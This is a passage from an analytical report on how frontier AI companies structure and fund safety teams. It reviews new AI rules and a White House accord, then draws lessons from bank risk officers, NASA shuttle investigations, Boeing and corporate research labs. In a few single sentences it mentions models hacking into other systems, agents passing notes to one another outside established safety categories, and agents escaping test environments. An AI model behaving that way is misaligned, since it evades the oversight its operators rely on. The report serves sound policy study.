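New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law. In Europe, signatories of the Code can cite a policy of not retaliating, "in any form", against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, if those people reasonably believe the information is true. The experts who led the drafting thought existing legal protections were too limited and asked for a dedicated channel to the AI Office, which opened one in November 2025.

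### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers that each company agreed to put in place:

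1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

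The accord is voluntary and specifies no penalty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, in a passage quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

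The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the government's AI task force set some at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

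The dates are looser than they appear. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported that the board committees must meet by the end of January. But in the White House's version, the companies only "aim" to hold that meeting, according to Stan's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 30 December and wait years for a report.

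OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees for safety, and OpenAI's has legal force under the terms it agreed with two state attorneys general. The fourth layer may therefore change little at either company. At Meta and SpaceX, a committee would be new or newly important, but at each company one shareholder can replace its members.

None of the four layers requires research on future systems. The internal team has to check existing controls, so its work is closer to auditing than to the research Superalignment did. A company could meet every deadline and still close its last long-term research group.

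| Rule or pledge | What it asks of the organisation | Who enforces it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Four assigned responsibilities, with "appropriate" staff, money and compute | European Commission, under the AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Published account of internal governance; anonymous reporting channel | California's Attorney General | Since January 2026 |
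| RAISE Act | Published framework similar to California's | New York's authorities | From January 2027 |
| White House accord | Controls, checking team, outside auditor, board committee | Nobody | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |

### Would a required team last longer?

A manager who wants to close a voluntary team only has to convince other managers. If a rule requires the team's work, the manager also has to show a regulator who will do it instead, and the company's lawyers will probably object before the regulator does. A company could also argue that spending more on risk staff than its competitors do would help nobody, as Anthropic argued in February 2026 about being the only company to stop. That argument is weaker when a rule requires all of them to spend the money.

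OpenAI dropped persuasion from the main categories of its own *Preparedness Framework*, but it still covers harmful manipulation in its document for Californian and European regulators. The European Code may be the reason, because it requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Nobody outside the company knows how many people there work on the subject.

That example also supports the opposing argument, because a company can comply only on paper. Meyer and Rowan would expect it to appoint a monitoring executive, publish a diagram and carry on as before. A team created this way might be worse than none if it reassured regulators who would otherwise have examined the company more closely.

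A team structure fixed by law may also not suit the next danger. When OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in the spring of 2026, the problem fit neither its safety categories nor its security categories. A hypothetical 2024 law requiring one team for biology and another for hacking would not have helped. According to University of Technology Sydney guidance on companies in general, many start with a dedicated AI governance body and plan to fold it into existing structures as they gain experience. A law that fixed the initial structure would prevent this even where it made sense. The European Code mostly avoids this problem by prescribing responsibilities and letting companies decide which teams carry them out.

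Compliance work could also absorb a risk team. Signatories of the Code have to write a report on each new model and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed. Risk specialists are the obvious people to write these reports. Regulators can measure reporting more easily than foresight, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict that reporting takes priority.

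These rules show clearly what companies have promised, but most of the duties are too recent to have measurably affected how long teams last or what resources they receive. SpaceX may be the first real test. Elon Musk, who has defended doing without a separate safety department, has now promised to form an internal safety team by 31 December. If that team has staff, compute and some influence over Grok a year later, a pledge without penalties will have created a team that Musk had not wanted.

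## What banks, space agencies and corporate laboratories show

For decades, banks, NASA and large industrial companies have been trying arrangements like those in the new AI rules. Researchers have compared dozens of banks before and after a financial crisis, and official investigators of two space shuttle disasters could question witnesses and read internal documents. None of this work concerns a team like OpenAI's Superalignment, and some of it applies to AI companies much better than the rest.

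### Whom a bank's risk chief reports to

A bank's chief risk officer sometimes has to tell colleagues who are making money that they are taking too much risk. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) asked whether it matters whom this officer reports to. They collected data on 372 American banks in 2006, the last full year before the crisis, and measured shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They also measured profits relative to shareholders' equity.

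They could establish reporting lines for only 85 banks, mostly larger ones. Shares in those 85 banks lost 26% on average. After allowing for differences in size, capital, lending and governance, they estimated that banks whose risk chief reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better, and banks whose risk chief reported to the chief executive about 28 points worse, than banks with neither arrangement. Their explanation is that a chief executive who wants growth may not give warnings enough attention.

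These differences are very large, but they come from few banks. Seven risk chiefs reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so two or three unusual banks could account for much of the result.

In one estimate, banks with a board risk committee had returns 31 points lower than banks without one, but each committee meeting per year was associated with an increase of almost 5 points. On those figures, a committee had to meet about seven times a year for its bank to do better than a bank without one, and the average committee met about four times. A committee that rarely meets probably doesn't cause losses by itself. Some banks may have set one up for appearances, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, or other directors may have stopped worrying about risk once a committee existed.

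Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some estimates did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspected that boards had pushed managers to maximise shareholders' returns beforehand. So independent directors added to an AI company's board may not favour caution.

### The standing of risk managers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied how much standing risk managers had, instead of whom they reported to. They scored 72 bank holding companies, which together held 78% of American banking assets in 2007, on an index with six parts:

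- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk chief's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with experience in finance
- whether the committee meets more often than the average one

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 5% to 13% less tail risk the following year, depending on the method. That would reduce tail risk from the average of 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a modest improvement. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

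Banks with higher risk management scores had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years, so investors seem to have valued strong risk management only when things went wrong. This fits Repenning and Sterman's point that prevention gets little credit, and it means a risk chief can't count on the share price to justify the department's budget in a quiet year.

Having a chief risk officer was not enough by itself to protect banks. The share of banks in the sample with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, when the industry was in its worst crisis for decades.

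### Do careful banks choose strong risk officers?

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk chief. The risk chief would then be a sign of the bank's caution rather than its cause. Similarly, if Anthropic turned out to have fewer serious incidents than xAI, the founders' attitudes could explain both that difference and how each company is organised.

Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused them. For 75 banks that already existed in 1998, they also took into account how badly each had done in the 1998 financial crisis, a rough guide to its appetite for risk. The advantage of reporting to the board remained. But they conceded that they had no valid "instrument", something that changes a bank's structure for reasons unrelated to its caution.

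Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture, and still found less tail risk after years with a higher score. But they found that the banks that suffered most in 1998 had not strengthened their risk management more than others afterwards. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, which makes the doubt more serious.

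Many banks improved their risk management between 1998 and 2000. For each bank, Ellul and Yerramilli also calculated the average improvement among other banks of similar size and used it as an instrument to predict the bank's own score in later years. This prediction should not depend on how cautious the bank itself was. Banks with higher predicted scores still had less tail risk.

This is a clever test, but banks of similar size also tend to share regulators and lines of business, which could have affected their later risk directly. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk managers restrain banks, that banks' changing appetites for risk also matter, and that the two effects are very difficult to separate.

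### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, provided a better test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Some banks already complied. If these committees and officers reduce risk, the banks that had to add them should have become safer relative to the banks that already complied. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, found no evidence that they did.

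*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports 120 estimates based on data from 2005 to 2018 and five measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3% of the estimates, rose significantly in 14%, and showed no clear change in 83%. The study also compares banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. There were too few banks near $50 billion to do the same for chief risk officers, so the evidence on that role is thinner.

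An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), reported strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed. Something else in the law, or in those years, probably made banks safer.

The two sets of findings can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well paid a risk chief was, while the law could only require banks to fill the post. A bank that doesn't want a risk chief can appoint someone agreeable. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also pointed out that a bank with more trust in its controls might deliberately take more risk, so the new roles could have been useful without lowering total risk. Still, their study is discouraging for the White House accord, which requires companies to form internal safety teams whether or not they see the need.

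In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. They found that banks with a chief risk officer used more of the riskiest new derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets, but no more of the older, safer kinds. JP Morgan's holdings of credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when the bank promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008, according to figures from the University of Toronto.

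Pernell and colleagues suggested two reasons. Risk managers had lost influence during the 1990s boom and regained it by promising to get the most profit for a given amount of risk, so they came to favour the new derivatives. Managers on the trading desks may also have monitored their own risk-taking less because someone else was now responsible for it.

The finding has weaknesses, because banks that planned to trade complicated derivatives had good reason to hire a risk chief first, and the whole credit derivatives market was growing very fast. But similar effects are plausible in AI. A safety team that has to prove its worth to a product group may start to describe its work as a way to launch sooner. Engineers may also check their own work less carefully if they think the safety team will catch any problem.

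### The limits of a good reporting line

Silicon Valley Bank had the reporting line that Aebi and colleagues would recommend, and it failed in March 2023. Its chief risk officer reported directly to the board's risk committee, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). But the post was empty for about eight months in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) reports that Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and Kim Olson took over in December.

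Silicon Valley Bank had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates went from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% that December. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, found that the bank had removed its protection against higher rates just as rates began to rise.

The bank had bought most of those bonds while it still had a risk chief, so the vacancy was not the only problem. Its assets had also grown from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion in roughly four years. The inspector general criticised its three lines of defence and its directors, who had no experience of large banks and did not hold managers to account. Reporting to a board helps only if its members understand what they are told, and Clifford Rossi, a former risk chief at a division of Citigroup, told ThinkAdvisor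 that the bank's risk committee seemed to lack expertise in managing risk.

OpenAI left its Preparedness team without a head for about ten months in 2025 and early 2026, somewhat longer than Silicon Valley Bank's vacancy. Rossi said his post at Citigroup had been open for eight months before he arrived in 2007, so long gaps may be fairly normal, though they still leave a company without anyone senior to press an unwelcome point.

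Regulators do not fully solve the problem either. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) concluded that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the weaknesses they found.

American rules require the risk chief at the largest banks to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. These rules protect the risk chief's position more than the jobs of the staff below. In *Most banks add ERM heads*, a 2026 survey of 52 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, bank-wide risk teams said their duties were expanding to cover threats such as AI, but most also said their staff numbers were flat or falling.

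### Two shuttle disasters at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in cold weather because rubber seals in the boosters might fail. Managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster, found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that discussion.

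The commission's 1986 report has a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program". At two of the NASA centres responsible for the shuttle, the safety offices reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. NASA had also cut their staff. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth on its flight safety.

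The commission recommended a safety office independent of the programmes, led by a senior official who reported directly to the head of NASA. NASA created one the same year, and it appeared to be structurally separate.

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers tried to get photographs of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found them passive.

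The board's explanation was largely about money. The headquarters safety office had little direct authority over the people who worked on shuttle safety, who depended on the shuttle programme for resources and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. NASA had followed the Rogers Commission's advice about the organisation chart without making its safety staff independent in practice. A risk team that has to ask a research head for compute is in a similar position to those staff.

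The Columbia board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request for an exception to them. The shuttle programme could then no longer waive a rule just because following it would delay a launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

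NASA set up such an authority in early 2005 under its chief engineer. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon changed the design, and from 2006 NASA delegated much of the authority to engineering and safety managers at its field centres. This was a kind of embedding in which the managers worked close to the programmes but had independent funding and could take a disagreement up their own chain of command.

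In June 2006, soon after the new arrangement began, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off one part of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

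That safe return doesn't prove Griffin right, since most risky launches succeed. But the warning reached Griffin, who made the decision, under the names of the people who gave it, and the public soon knew he had overruled them. No comparable record is public for OpenAI's Astra decision or for any other frontier model.

NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, the second of them Columbia, and none in the 22 flights that followed. If the danger had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about 67%. NASA would have needed far more flights to show from accidents alone that its reforms worked.

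NASA also had no competitor taking its customers and no shares to sell, but it still had launch dates to meet. Before the Columbia accident, its managers were working towards a fixed deadline for the space station. So a frontier developer without commercial pressure could still treat its safety staff much as NASA did.

### Boeing's engineers

Boeing changed its reporting lines after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Its engineers had mostly reported to the managers of individual aircraft programmes, who were responsible for costs and delivery dates. In September 2019 the company announced that the engineers would instead report to its chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. It also set up a safety organisation with access to a new board committee.

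Most engineers could keep working on the same aircraft with the same colleagues, but someone outside the programme would now judge their performance. This arrangement is close to the compromise that March's simulation suggests for risk researchers.

In January 2024 a fuselage panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. This was a factory fault, so it is weak evidence about whether engineers had become freer to object. The following month, experts convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported on a related change, which affected Boeing employees who approve designs on the regulator's behalf. They thought managers now had fewer opportunities to interfere with these employees but could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. An AI company that moves its researchers' reporting line should also check who decides their bonuses.

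### Corporate science and separate innovation units

Risk staff at banks and aircraft makers mainly check present risks. Research on future systems is more like the work of corporate laboratories, which have been shrinking. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, covers listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. It counts scientific papers by company researchers and estimates the value investors and acquirers placed on a company's scientific research and on its patents.

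Company scientists in a range of industries published less over time. The value attached to scientific research fell, while the value attached to patents held steady. The decline was associated with foreign competition and with companies narrowing their range of businesses. Arora and colleagues found no sign that science had become less useful for invention, so companies apparently still wanted the results of research but were less willing to do it themselves.

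Arora and colleagues considered whether companies had simply stopped publishing their research, but didn't think this explained the trend. Their results are associations, so they don't prove that foreign competition or narrower businesses caused the decline.

The study suggests that a long-term research group can shrink without anyone doubting its quality. A company that gives up chemistry research can often buy a discovery from a university or a start-up, but a frontier AI developer can't so easily buy research on its own unreleased models, because outsiders would need access to the models and a lot of compute. This gives AI companies a reason to keep the work in-house, if they think they need it.

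In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries to learn how established companies should organise such work.

| Structure | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter produced a real innovation |
| Cross-functional team outside the usual hierarchy | 9 | None did |
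| Separate unit with little support from senior managers | 4 | None did |
| Separate unit joined to the rest of the company at senior level | 15 | More than 90% succeeded |

They called the last structure ambidextrous. The new unit has its own staff, processes and culture, but its head sits on the same senior team as the heads of the established business. In eight cases a company switched to this structure from another, and performance improved substantially in seven of them.

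These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because O'Reilly and Tushman chose the cases and judged the outcomes themselves, and the groups are small. The comparison is also partly circular, since the definition of an ambidextrous unit includes support from senior managers. The result may mainly show that projects do better when powerful people want them to succeed.

Superalignment looked somewhat like an ambidextrous unit while Ilya Sutskever was a director and helped to run it. After November 2023 it looked more like one of the four unsupported teams. O'Reilly and Tushman's results would have predicted trouble from then on, even without a change in its place on the organisation chart.

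Some of the advice would backfire for a risk team. One of their successful examples is the newspaper USA Today, which kept its website as a separate unit but had the editors of its different media meet every day. It also replaced executives' separate bonuses with a common one tied to growth across the whole business. This gave the newspaper's managers a reason to help the website, but it would also give a head of risk a reason to approve launches.

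Unlike a risk team, an innovation unit offers the rest of the company a share of future profits. Its senior sponsor can tell colleagues that the new product will eventually pay for itself, and they can later check that claim against sales. A risk team's sponsor has to ask the same colleagues to pay to prevent harm that may never happen, much of which would fall on people outside the company.

### Which comparison fits which kind of work

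Researchers studying banks had daily share prices, records of bad loans and enough banks to compare. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and has had no catastrophic losses. A study like Ellul and Yerramilli's would have to use lesser incidents, such as AI agents escaping their test environments, which may be a poor guide to rarer and larger dangers. Share prices would also be a poor measure, because shareholders can't lose more than their investment, however much damage a model does.

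The shuttle cases are the closest parallel to testing models before release. NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals and loose foam on earlier flights, but the agency failed to act on that evidence. OpenAI was in a similar position in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Independent funding and a named person with the authority to say no could help in such cases.

They would help less with a danger that no current model has shown. The corporate laboratories are the better comparison for that work, because the difficulty is to keep funding research whose value nobody can yet demonstrate.
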